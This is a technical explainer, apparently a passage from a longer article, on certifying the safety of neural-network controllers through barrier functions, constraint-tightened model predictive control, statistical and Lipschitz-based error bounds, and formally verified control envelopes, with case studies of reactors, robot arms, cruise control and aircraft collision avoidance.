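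Even with no margin, a small error can take the system only a limited distance outside the safe set. Suppose the reference also satisfies the barrier condition slightly outside the safe set, with α(h) = ah and a sensitivity of at most b. Then the larger set h ≥ −bε/a is invariant, because at its edge the reference must raise h at a rate of at least bε, which is enough to offset the error. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. For the robot with zero margin, an error of 0.1 m/s enlarges the guaranteed set by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 metres, so the robot stays at least 0.8 metres from the wall. Designers who need a full metre can place the barrier at 1.2 metres, which is a simple form of constraint tightening.

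Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, apply this reasoning to a network. They write every requirement on the action, such as a barrier condition for each obstacle, as A + B·u < 0, where A and B depend on the state. The standard method solves an optimisation problem for the smallest action that meets all the requirements, and this action often lies exactly on a limit. Mestres and colleagues minimise a different function:

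$$J(u) = \sum_i \frac{\|B_i\|^2 + \|u\|^2}{-2\,(A_i + B_i\cdot u)}$$

J goes to infinity as the action approaches any of the limits, so the best action always leaves some slack. For one requirement and a single-number action, the minimum has a formula:

$$u = -\frac{A + \sqrt{A^2 + B^4}}{B}, \qquad A + Bu = -\sqrt{A^2 + B^4}$$

Dividing the slack by the sensitivity |B| shows that this controller tolerates action errors of up to √(A² + B⁴)/|B|. For the robot at one metre, A = 0.3 and B = 1, so it drives away at 1.34 m/s and tolerates errors of up to 1.04 m/s, whereas the smallest permitted action leaves no room for error. The greater tolerance requires more control effort, as it did with the laws −0.7x and −0.3x.

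With several requirements there is no such formula, so Mestres and colleagues trained networks to approximate the minimum. The networks take the numbers A and B as inputs instead of the state, so one network can serve many different plants. For two actions and two requirements, they trained a small network with 64 neurons per layer on 25,113 examples. In their first example, the network took 0.053 milliseconds per action, compared with 1.72 for the standard optimisation and 4.7 for computing the true minimum starting from the network's guess.

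If the network's error never exceeds some bound σ, input-to-state safety guarantees that the system stays within a slightly enlarged safe set. Every simulated run with the network stayed safe, and some ended near the target instead of on it, as expected with a small persistent error. But simulations from selected starting points do not establish σ, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may violate the requirements at some states. Their alternative network has a last layer that moves any forbidden action to a permitted one. It took 0.2 milliseconds and needs no error threshold, but its output is no longer smooth.

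A designer can also train the controller to make violations smaller. *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) trains a network to steer a robot between obstacles. The method divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it computes a set containing every state the robot could reach from there, and it penalises the network for any overlap between that set and the obstacles. If some overlap remains after training, its size is an upper bound on the violation. Whether that violation is acceptable depends on what lies beyond the boundary, since a robot can usually cross a painted line by ten centimetres but not a wall.

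### Staying close to a trusted loop

Barrier functions need a formula for the safe set. Engineers sometimes have a reference loop that they trust as a whole instead, and want to know how closely the network's loop will follow it. Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, study the difference between the two loops as a dynamical system of its own. Let y be the output of the loop with the network π, and ŷ the output of the loop with the reference π*. They split the difference between the two actions:

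$$\pi(y) - \pi^*(\hat y) = \big[\pi(y) - \pi(\hat y)\big] + \big[\pi(\hat y) - \pi^*(\hat y)\big]$$

The first bracket is the network's reaction to the deviation so far, and the slope of the network limits it. The second is the network's error along the reference run. Zenati and colleagues describe this error, and the parts of the plant that the linear model leaves out, by integral quadratic constraints. These are inequalities that limit what an uncertain component can output over time for a given input. A numerical solver then looks for a small γ such that

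$$\|y - \hat y\| \le \gamma\sqrt{\|y\|^2 + \|\hat y\|^2}, \qquad \text{which implies} \qquad \|y - \hat y\| < \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|\hat y\|$$

Here ‖y‖ is the square root of the integral of y² over the whole run.

The first test uses a half-metre robot arm. For angles of up to 90 degrees, the network's action differs from the reference action by at most 0.2. The solver returned γ = 0.05669, so the arm's deviation stays within 12.02 percent of the reference motion. In two simulated runs, the ratio that γ limits peaked at about 0.045 and 0.051, so the limit is fairly tight.

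The 12.02 percent limit applies to deviation integrated over the whole run, so it does not rule out a brief swing large enough to hit something. Zenati and colleagues also derive a condition that limits the largest momentary deviation, but their software could not compute it. A percentage limit also allows no deviation when the reference arm stays at rest, so the network's error must be zero there, which a flat limit of 0.2 on the error does not ensure.

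The second test simulates a Mars landing from about 6.2 kilometres up, with a network of three hidden layers of 40 neurons. The analysis limits the deviation to between 9.88 and 19.92 percent of the reference in the three position coordinates, and to between 1.19 and 2.44 percent in the velocities. Zenati and colleagues plot two runs that stay within these limits, but label one a failed landing. Staying close to a reference proves safety only if the allowed deviation is smaller than the reference's distance from failure, and a lander has almost no room for error in the last few metres.

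### Comparing two networks

Sometimes the trusted controller is itself a network, as when engineers prove that a loop is safe and then retrain its network on new data. *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) aims to reuse the old proof. The new loop is also safe if its states stay within a distance ζ of the old loop's states and the old reachable set is more than ζ from the unsafe states.

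It is not enough to know that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on the same input. After the first step the loops are in different states, so the networks receive different inputs. Habeeb and colleagues therefore call two networks N₁ and N₂ (L, ε)-conformant if

$$\|N_1(x_1) - N_2(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\| + \varepsilon$$

for all pairs of inputs in a given region. (This L describes the networks, not the loop.) For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the distance between the two loops after k steps is then at most

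$$\|B\varepsilon\|\;\frac{1 - (\|A\| + \|B\|L)^k}{1 - (\|A\| + \|B\|L)}$$

or ‖Bε‖k if ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L equals 1. This is the growth formula again, with ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L as the factor per step.

To check conformance, they join the two networks into one larger network that takes both inputs and returns the distance between the inputs and the distance between the outputs. An ordinary verifier can then search for a pair of inputs that breaks the inequality. They tried this on five networks they had trained to land a rocket by controlling its thrust. The verifier usually found violations within seconds, but took longer to prove there were none.

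The formula was then compared with simulations that start at a height of 60 and a speed of 40, with L = 1 and ε = 2. For the rocket model, the factor per step is 1.101, and the formula limits the distance to 3.20 after ten steps. A second model, in which height and speed also shrink by 20 percent per step on their own, has a factor of 0.901 and a limit of 1.3079 after ten steps. The simulated distances were always smaller than these limits. Over longer runs, the second model's limit levels off at about 2, but the rocket model's limit reaches almost 30,000 after 100 steps, which is too large to be useful for a rocket that starts at a height of 60.

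The formula is pessimistic because it uses only the sizes of the gains and drops the minus sign in the control law, so it counts a correction as an amplification. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and a network that copies the law −0.7x, L = 0.7 is the natural choice. The factor per step is then 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, and the threshold for ten steps from zero is 0.0015. For the weaker law −0.3x, the factor is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.0088, so the formula ranks the two controllers in the wrong order. Conformance is most useful for short runs, or for plants that settle by themselves and controllers that react gently.

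### Errors on the expert's states only

The growth formula requires a limit on the network's error at every state the system visits while the network controls it. Much of robot learning has no such limit. In behaviour cloning, a network learns from recordings of an expert, such as a human operator or a slower controller, and developers measure its error on the states that the expert visited. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low error on these states does not guarantee success in the closed loop. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that small errors take the robot to states that are rare in the recordings, where the network makes further errors.

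The split that Zenati and colleagues use shows what is missing. If x_k is the network's state and z_k the expert's state after k steps, then

$$\|x_{k+1} - z_{k+1}\| \le L_{NN}\,\|x_k - z_k\| + L_u\,|e(z_k)|$$

This version needs the error only on the expert's states, where developers can measure it. But L_NN is now the growth factor of the loop with the network, and training does not ensure that this loop is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned loop satisfies the stability condition with C and ρ, and the network has Lipschitz constant L, the extra cost of its runs is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its total error on the expert's states.

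They also prove that this is not guaranteed. Imitation can fail even on plants that are stable both without control and under the expert's control. The extra cost then grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. The result applies to every learning method that uses only the expert's runs and returns a smooth, memoryless controller, provided any randomness in the controller does not depend on the state. For plants that are unstable without control, the growth is 2^H, and no choice of controller avoids it.

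The proof centers on a pair of plants with two coordinates each. The two plants' experts react identically to the second coordinate, and the recordings show only that reaction. The learner therefore has to choose its reaction to the first coordinate, a number a, without knowing which plant it is controlling. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies a deviation in the first coordinate by 1.5 + a in one plant and by −0.875 + a in the other. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which gives 1.1875 and −1.1875, so the deviation grows by almost 19 percent per step in both. The first plant is stable without control only because its coordinates counteract each other, and the reaction to the second coordinate that the learner copies from the expert cancels this effect.

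In simulations of a plant built on this principle, the learned controllers performed worse as training went on, even though their error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than every learned controller because the plant settles by itself if nothing drives it away.

Earlier theory was more optimistic. Ross and Bagnell showed that the expected cost grows with the square of the number of steps, as *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) recounts. Their analysis uses the probability of a wrong action, which suits a controller that picks from a short list. A network that outputs a continuous number almost never matches the expert exactly, so this probability can be 1 even for an excellent copy. Rounding the actions to a finite list avoids the problem but introduces errors that Simchowitz and colleagues warn can also grow exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with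 Action Quantization* (2026) rounds the actions and tries to limit these errors.

None of this undermines a threshold that designers derive from a plant model and check at every state in the safe set. Simchowitz and colleagues stress that their result depends on the plant being unknown. If it were known, the learner could be restricted to controllers that stabilise it, although finding one may take a lot of computation.

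For unknown plants, an established remedy is DAgger, which runs the learned controller, asks the expert for the right action at the states it reaches, and retrains on the answers. The expert must be available throughout training. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two simpler changes can also prevent the error from growing exponentially.

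The first is action chunking, in which the network plans several actions at once and the robot carries them out without measuring the state in between. If the plant is stable on its own, errors fade during each chunk, and the total deviation is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the run. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to execute them in full, because planning ahead and then correcting at every step does not help. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast inner controller holds them at the commanded position.

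For plants that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's actions in some recordings but store the actions the expert intended. These recordings show how the expert recovers from small deviations. Other recordings must stay free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the path the network should learn. In a simulated running task, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. Both guarantees limit the average deviation over random starting states, so a rare run could still leave the safe set.

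## Designing a predictive controller around a chosen error threshold

For the crosswind car and the robot on the conveyor belt, the threshold came from an existing reference controller. Designers who build the reference controller themselves can reverse this order. They choose a threshold that a network can realistically meet, construct a reference that tolerates errors of that size, and then train the network to stay within the threshold. Model predictive control suits this approach because its calculation includes limits on states and actions, which designers can change to make room for errors.

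### Planning at every step

A predictive controller contains a model of the plant, x⁺ = f(x, u). At each step it measures the state x and searches for the sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted cost:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) + V(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x,\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in X_T$$

N is the horizon. The cost ℓ usually combines the distance from a target with the control effort, and V estimates the cost that remains after the last planned step. X contains the allowed states and U the allowed actions. The controller applies only the first action, u₀. One step later, it measures the state and solves the problem again, so each new plan accounts for any errors since the last one.

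A plan of N steps could satisfy every limit and still end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable, such as a car at full speed just short of a wall. The last condition prevents this by requiring the plan to end in the terminal set X_T, an invariant set around the target in which a simple backup law satisfies all the limits indefinitely.

If the model is exact, a controller that has a valid plan now will also have one at the next step. It can drop the first action of the old plan, keep the rest and add one action from the backup law at the end. This property, called recursive feasibility, can fail if there is an error in the applied action. The optimal plan often runs exactly along a limit, so even a tiny error can put the next state outside X, where the problem has no solution.

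### Constraint tightening

To allow for the network's errors, the designer plans with stricter limits than the real ones. For example, suppose a plant's state is a single number x that changes as x⁺ = x + u and must satisfy |x| ≤ 10, and the network's actions are wrong by up to 0.5. The designer limits the planned |x| to 9.5 one step ahead, 9 two steps ahead and 8.5 three steps ahead.

Suppose the current plan reaches these limits exactly, going to 9.5, then 9, then 8.5. If the network's first prediction is 0.5 too low, the state becomes 10, which is still allowed. If the controller keeps the remaining actions of the old plan, the predicted states are now 9.5 after one step and 9 after two. These equal the limits for those steps, so the old actions are still valid. Only the third step needs a new action, and the designer has to choose the terminal set so that the backup law can supply it.

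Constraint tightening shrinks the limit at each planned step by the furthest that accumulated errors could have pushed the state by then. The error-growth formula gives this distance, r_i for step i, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the plant alone, ignoring any reduction in error from feedback.

The designer also shrinks the range of planned actions by the threshold ε, so that the actuator can deliver the planned action plus the error. A larger threshold is easier for the network to meet, but it leaves the controller less room to plan in.

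### A reactor with a threshold of 0.0051

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, worked out this order of design for neural networks and tried it on a simulated chemical reactor. The state is a temperature and a concentration, and the action is a coolant flow between 0 and 2. The desired operating point is unstable, so the reactor drifts away from it without control. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and plans 180 steps ahead. Solving the planning problem took 0.71 seconds on average, about seven times the interval between actions, while the network that replaced the solver took 3 milliseconds.

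The team chose an error threshold of 0.0051, about a quarter of one percent of the coolant range. The formula for r_i would have been useless here, because even a modest growth factor produces enormous numbers over 180 steps: a factor of 1.6 per step exceeds 10³⁶. An older tightening method that relies on Lipschitz constants in this way would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it could not represent a coolant flow that accurately.

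Hertneck and colleagues therefore gave the proof credit for feedback. They showed, by checking a grid of states, that a suitable feedback law draws any two nearby runs of the reactor together. In an appropriate measure of distance, the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.9956 per step. The percentage by which the limits shrink at planned step i is then a sum that levels off:

$$0.22\% \times \frac{1 - 0.9956^{\,i}}{1 - 0.9956}$$

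At the end of the plan this comes to about 27 percent. The tightening starts near zero and grows with i, so the controller can still use almost the full coolant range for the action it applies now. The choice of 0.0051 was not especially cautious, since a threshold four times as large would leave no permitted states by the end of the plan.

The training data came from solving the planning problem on a fine grid, which gave 1.6 million states with a valid plan. The network is small, with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons.

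### What 34,980 test runs establish

Hertneck and colleagues tested the network statistically to check the error between the grid points. They drew starting states at random from the set where a plan exists and simulated the reactor under the network's control until it reached the terminal set. A run passed if the network's output stayed within 0.0051 of the predictive controller's at every state in the run. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87 percent passed, so about 45 failed.

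Hoeffding's inequality turns this count into a guarantee. It limits the chance that an average of independent results, each between 0 and 1, lies far from its true value. Let μ be the true probability that a run from a random starting state passes, and μ̂ the fraction that passed among n test runs. For any margin m,

$$P\big(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge m\big) \le 2e^{-2nm^2}$$

If the designers accept a 1 percent chance of being misled by an unrepresentative sample, they set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for the margin:

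$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{5.30}{2 \times 34{,}980}} \approx 0.0087$$

Subtracting this from 0.9987 leaves 0.99. With 99 percent confidence, the network stays within the threshold along the whole run for at least 99 percent of starting states. The proof about the predictive controller applies to these states, so the reactor stays within its limits and settles near its operating point.

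The inequality makes no assumption about how the results are distributed, so it requires many more runs than an exact calculation for pass-or-fail results. Its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. To establish 99.99 percent with the inequality, the team would need 265 million runs without failure, while the exact calculation needs only about 46,000. For the 45 failures in 34,980 runs, the exact calculation supports a figure of about 99.8 percent instead of 99.

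Hoeffding's inequality holds for a number of runs fixed in advance, but the published algorithm adds runs until the test succeeds, and retrains the network if it never does. This weakens the guarantee, because each extra attempt gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck. Allowing for ten attempts would widen the margin only from 0.0087 to 0.0104, which the exact calculation more than offsets.

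The choice to test whole runs matters more. Testing single states would have taken less work, but most runs of a network that is accurate at 99 percent of states could still include a state where it is inaccurate. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, prove a single-state guarantee for a related quantity, how far a network's plan falls short of the best plan on the controller's objective. They point out that a bound with exceptions at some states does not by itself establish that the control loop is stable or stays within its limits.

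The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer. Every state along every test run required another solution of the planning problem.

### A robot arm shares the budget with its model

The reactor in those tests behaved exactly as its model predicted, which no real machine does. Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, moved the method to a real robot arm and charged the model's inaccuracy to the same budget as the network's error. If the tightened controller tolerates a total shift of w_total in the next state, and the model can be wrong by up to w_model, then the network may cause a shift of at most

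$$w_{\text{network}} = w_{\text{total}} - w_{\text{model}}$$

They estimated the second term by comparing recorded movements of the arm with the model's predictions. For the controller that plans every 400 milliseconds, the largest mismatch was 0.06, and they designed for 0.1 to leave a margin. A more accurate model reduces this term and so loosens the limit on the network's error, as a better sensor did for the car in the crosswind.

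Nubert and colleagues also changed how they measure the network's error. They compare the next states that the network's action and the reference action lead to, instead of comparing the actions themselves. An error in the action then counts for less in states where the arm hardly responds to it, so fewer harmless errors fail the test.

In thousands of runs on the real arm, with the optimisation running online, the predictive controller never brought the arm close to hitting an obstacle. The network was much harder to certify. Its 11 inputs are the angles and speeds of four joints and the three coordinates of the target position. The team simplified the task by dropping all obstacles except the arm's own body, collected about 50 million training examples and trained a network with 20 hidden layers and roughly 5 million parameters. This network met the criterion at only about 90 percent of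 the sampled points.

That is far too low for a guarantee about whole runs. If failures occurred at random, only 12 percent of 20-step runs would have none, so the team claims no such guarantee for the network on the arm. They saw no failures in their experiments, but the arm sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits. This happened mainly because measurement noise passed through a strong feedback term that the design had not allowed for. The network did cut the response time from 400–800 milliseconds to at most 40.

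### A bound for the states between the samples

Alsmeier and colleagues keep the tightened predictive controller but replace the test runs with a calculation. Their 2026 paper extends an earlier result that *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) tried on a simulated pendulum. The idea is that a network accurate at the training samples cannot be far wrong between them if the samples are close together and neither the network nor the reference changes too quickly.

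The proof takes a few lines. Let κ be the predictive controller and κ_NN the network. Suppose the network's error is at most ε_D at every training sample, and every state x has a sample x* within distance δ. Adding and subtracting the values at the sample gives

$$\kappa_{NN}(x) - \kappa(x) = \big[\kappa_{NN}(x) - \kappa_{NN}(x^*)\big] + \big[\kappa_{NN}(x^*) - \kappa(x^*)\big] + \big[\kappa(x^*) - \kappa(x)\big]$$

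The first bracket is the change in the network's output between the sample and x, which is at most L_NN δ if L_NN is the network's Lipschitz constant. The second is the training error, at most ε_D. The third is the change in the reference, at most L_MPC δ. Together,

$$|e(x)| \le \varepsilon_D + (L_{NN} + L_{MPC})\,\delta$$

The error stays within the threshold ε if the right-hand side does, so the samples must be at least this close:

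$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{NN} + L_{MPC}}$$

Designers can calculate this spacing before training the final network. They then only need to check that the trained network meets the values they assumed for ε_D and L_NN.

In the paper's main example, a simulated reactor, the state consists of four concentrations and the action is the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per litre. Alsmeier and colleagues set the threshold to 0.05, a tenth of that range, and allowed 0.01 of it for training error. They estimated the reference's Lipschitz constant as 3.1531 and chose 3.5 for the network. The required spacing is

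$$\delta = \frac{0.05 - 0.01}{3.5 + 3.1531} \approx 0.0060$$

Sampling the controller's working region at this spacing took 6,417,883 samples, each obtained by solving a planning problem. At an average of 20.73 milliseconds per problem, that amounts to roughly 37 hours of computation on a laptop.

The training procedure kept the network's Lipschitz constant below 3.5 by scaling down the weight matrices whenever an upper bound on the constant exceeded 3.5. This bound is the product of the matrices' norms and a factor for each activation function. The final value was 3.4999. The largest training error was 0.00138, well below the allowed 0.01.

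With these final values, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.041, almost fifty times the largest error in the simulated runs, 0.00086. The bound is this loose because the proof must cover the case where the network and the reference diverge as fast as their Lipschitz constants allow. A well-trained network's output changes almost in parallel with the reference's, but the formula doesn't account for this. Certifying a threshold of 0.01 with the same training error and constants would require a spacing of 0.0013 and about 3 billion samples, even though the existing network probably meets that threshold already.

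### The price of tightening

A loose threshold also has a cost, which a second example in the same paper illustrates. A simulated drone moves vertically in an allowed range of 60 metres in altitude and 50 metres per second in velocity. Its thrust command ranges from −30 to 30 newtons, and Alsmeier and colleagues set the threshold to 3 newtons. Their tightening uses the formula for r_i with L = 1.05 and L_u = 0.05, plus 0.001 per step for other disturbances. For a horizon of 30 steps, the last state that they tighten in this way is 29 steps ahead:

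$$r_{29} = \frac{1.05^{29} - 1}{0.05}\,(0.05 \times 3 + 0.001) \approx 9.4$$

The limits move inwards by this amount on both sides. By the end of the 30-step plan, which covers only a second and a half of flight, the usable altitude range has shrunk by about 31 percent and the usable velocity range by 37 percent. A 47-step plan would leave no permitted velocity, so the problem would have no solution from any starting state.

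The same calculation for the four-concentration reactor gives a loss of about 25 percent of each concentration's range by the end of a ten-step plan.

A threshold of 1 newton for the drone would have limited the loss to about 11 percent in altitude and 13 percent in velocity, but neither of the team's networks could have met it. The first was wrong by almost 2 newtons at its own training points, and the final one did little better. As the paper acknowledges, the formula assumes that nothing corrects an error during the rest of the plan, and a design that includes a feedback law might keep the accumulated error much smaller. The 2018 reactor had such a law, which made a horizon of 180 steps possible, though with a far stricter threshold.

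Tightening the limits reduces performance as well as the size of the region where the controller works. A controller with stricter limits may have to approach its target more slowly or stay further from an efficient operating point that lies near a limit. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to look for alternatives.

### How much each guarantee covers

The 2018 certificate leaves up to 1 percent of starting states without a guarantee. A run that exceeds the threshold does not necessarily end badly, because the predictive controller may tolerate larger errors than its proof covers. But the exceptions could lie close together, perhaps in a corner of the state space where the reactor is hardest to control. The reactor and its network contain no randomness, so a starting state that fails once will fail every time. The 1 percent limit also applies only to starting states drawn evenly from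 the permitted region. If a plant operator usually starts the reactor in one corner of that region, the real failure rate could be zero or much higher than 1 percent.

The 2026 bound has no such exceptions if its assumptions hold. The weakest assumption is the value of L_MPC, the steepest slope of the predictive controller. Nobody has a formula for the controller, so Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_MPC by comparing nearby actions at 10,000 states and taking the largest result. Like the largest error in a test, this is only a lower bound on the true value. Because the training error turned out smaller than planned, the threshold of 0.05 would still hold if the true constant were as high as 4.6, about 45 percent above the estimate. A slope steeper than that would break the guarantee even in a narrow region, and a sample of 10,000 states in four dimensions could miss it.

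A predictive controller's output can also jump where the best plan switches strategy, such as from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. A continuous network cannot stay within 0.05 of the reference on both sides of a jump larger than 0.1. The proof avoids this problem by requiring each state to have a nearby sample in the same smooth region. With random disturbances, the loop will almost surely never land exactly on a boundary between regions. Evenly spaced samples can still miss a narrow region, however, and the paper leaves users to ensure that the sampling requirement is met.

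The simulations cannot settle these doubts. All 100 runs of the four-concentration reactor stayed within the threshold, but even if all the starting states had been random, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee this for only 84 percent of starting states.

A more basic obstacle is the number of samples, which grows in proportion to (R/δ)ⁿ for a region of width R with n state variables. The four-concentration reactor needed the equivalent of about 50 samples per variable. At that rate, the robot arm's 11 inputs would require about 5 × 10¹⁸ samples, a hundred billion times as many as the team collected. The number of runs the statistical test needs under Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the number of variables, but the arm's network was not good enough to pass the test.

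Other methods have the same difficulty with estimated constants. In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) reused the 2018 reactor and its threshold of 0.0051, but replaced the network with kernel interpolation, which fits a smooth surface exactly through the samples. Kernel theory gives an error bound at every state. They needed 1.56 million samples and 10.3 hours, and the largest error at 90,000 test states was 0.00246, about half the threshold. The bound depends on the norm, which measures how strongly the reference controller varies and so serves the same purpose as the Lipschitz constant. Tokmak and colleagues extrapolate the norm from the samples, a heuristic that they say can fail.

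Two members of that team returned to the problem with a third researcher in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026). They explain that, in general, finite samples can only underestimate the norm, and that heuristic estimates void the safety guarantees built on them. Their method infers the norm from how quickly the interpolation improves as samples are added. On the reactor, the resulting error bound held at all 10,000 grid points. The underlying theory is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so they concede that applying it to a finite number remains partly heuristic. This difficulty does not arise for linear plants, because optimisation can compute the network's worst-case error exactly.

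Some designers avoid the threshold. Wang and colleagues let the network propose a plan, then correct it with a few rounds of simpler optimisation until it satisfies the original limits. This requires no tightening of the limits but takes extra time at every step. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), the proof that the plant stays within its limits assumes an exact plant model but does not depend on the network. The paper also uses Hoeffding's inequality, but only to estimate how often the loop uses the network's proposals and how its cost compares with that of the full predictive controller.

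## Sets of permitted actions proved safe in advance

Distance from a reference controller measures safety only indirectly. In the cruise control example, a network that brakes 1 m/s² harder than the reference has the same error as one that brakes 1 m/s² more weakly, but only the weaker braking can cause a collision. Some networks, like the one on the InnoCube satellite, have no reference controller.

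The alternative is to work out which actions are safe in each state and require the network to choose one of them. A control envelope lists the permitted actions for every state. The limit on the vancomycin dose was a simple control envelope. If a reference controller exists, the envelope also gives an error threshold for each state, which is the distance from the reference action to the nearest action outside the envelope.

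### An envelope for cruise control

Teuber and colleagues use an envelope in which the car may always brake fully. It may choose another acceleration u only if full braking can still prevent a collision afterwards. If the car can brake at B and the controller acts at least every T seconds, this means

$$d - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}uT^2 > \frac{(v + uT)^2}{2B}$$

The left side is the gap after T seconds of acceleration u, and the right side is the distance the car then needs to stop closing in. (A further condition rules out a collision during the T seconds.) With B = 6 m/s², T = 0.1 seconds and a closing speed of 12 m/s, the envelope permits these actions:

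| Gap (m) | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 14 | any braking, or acceleration of up to 3.8 m/s² |
| 13 | braking at 1.0 m/s² or more |
| 12.5 | braking at 3.5 m/s² or more |
| 12 | braking at exactly 6 m/s² |

A network that always brakes fully would be safe but useless. Designers can train the network for comfort or fuel economy within the permitted set of actions without affecting the safety proof.

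### Proving an envelope safe for unlimited time

The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for machines that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, explain it with a robot that drives towards a wall. The robot is at distance p from the wall and chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. It can only drive forwards, at a speed of up to V. It avoids the wall if it never chooses a velocity that would cover more than the remaining distance in T seconds. In the logic, the safety claim is

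$$p \ge 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(v := *;\;\; ?(0 \le v \le V \,\wedge\, Tv \le p);\;\; \text{move}\big)^{*}\big]\;\; p \ge 0$$

The envelope consists of the expression v := *, which picks any velocity, and the test after the question mark, which discards any choice that fails it. "Move" stands for the plant, in which p decreases at the rate v for at most T seconds. The outer star repeats the whole cycle any number of times, and the square brackets mean that p ≥ 0 must hold after every run.

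The proof is by induction. If p ≥ 0 before a cycle, the robot covers at most Tv ≤ p during it, so p ≥ 0 afterwards. The set p ≥ 0 is therefore invariant, and the guarantee has no time limit. The proof leaves T and V as symbols, so it covers every robot of this kind. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the steps. It can also handle plants whose equations of motion have no closed-form solution, because an invariance proof needs only the rates of change.

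Finding a good envelope takes expertise, but researchers have begun to automate it. *CESAR* (2023) computes the conditions under which each action is safe. For a train that must stop before the end of its track, it permits braking everywhere and acceleration only if enough track remains. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose a safe strategy in plain English, to be translated later into formal constraints. A bad suggestion does no harm as long as a theorem prover checks the result.

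### From the envelope to a property of the network

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, connects this proof to a network. An existing tool, ModelPlex, first converts the envelope into a monitor, an arithmetic formula that is true only if the envelope permits a given action in a given state. Engineers originally used such monitors to check a controller while it runs. VerSAILLE instead asks a verifier to prove in advance that the network N satisfies the monitor at every state in the invariant set:

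$$\text{invariant}(x) \;\rightarrow\; \text{monitor}(x, N(x))$$

For the robot, this becomes

$$p \ge 0 \;\rightarrow\; 0 \le N(p) \le V \;\text{ and }\; T\,N(p) \le p$$

This property doesn't involve motion or time, so an open-loop verifier can check it. If it holds, the closed loop with the network is safe for any number of cycles. The proof constructs a program in the logic that behaves exactly like the network. From any state in the invariant set, this program takes only actions that the envelope permits, so the loop never leaves the set. This splits the verification in the same way as the three lemmas for the crosswind car.

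The network is allowed to take any action outside the invariant set. In the cruise control example, a car outside the set has already crashed or can no longer avoid a crash, so the network's action makes no difference.

These formulas contain squared speed, but most verifiers accept only linear limits. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool, N3V, which encloses each curved limit between straight pieces and divides the inputs into regions that a standard verifier can handle. If the verifier reports a possible violation, N3V checks it against the exact curve, which is feasible because the networks are piecewise linear and so reduce to a short linear formula around any input. For one aircraft network, a naive division could have produced 39 trillion queries, but N3V needed about 19,000.

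### What the case studies found

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise control network with 256 neurons. In 87 seconds, N3V found that the network chose unsafe actions for about 3 percent of its inputs, and simulations from some of these states ended in crashes. They retrained the network, starting about 13 percent of the practice runs in the unsafe regions, and repeated this once. N3V then proved the new network safe in 124 seconds, except in a tiny region with gaps of at most 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over. They also tried four closed-loop tools on 0.009 percent of the states. Only one produced a proof, which took 711 seconds and covered a tenth of a second.

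A second study concerned a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for which earlier research had supplied a proved envelope. The system uses eight networks of 270 neurons each, one for each previous advisory that restricts the pilot. For encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, N3V proved that the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of bad inputs. In one case, the system instructs a pilot who has been climbing on its advice to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. If the other aircraft is climbing or descending too, even the two proved networks have counterexamples.

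A third network steered a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but N3V still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew gusts at random, and the sequences that lead to a crash almost never occur by chance, but the envelope has to hold for every sequence within the limits.

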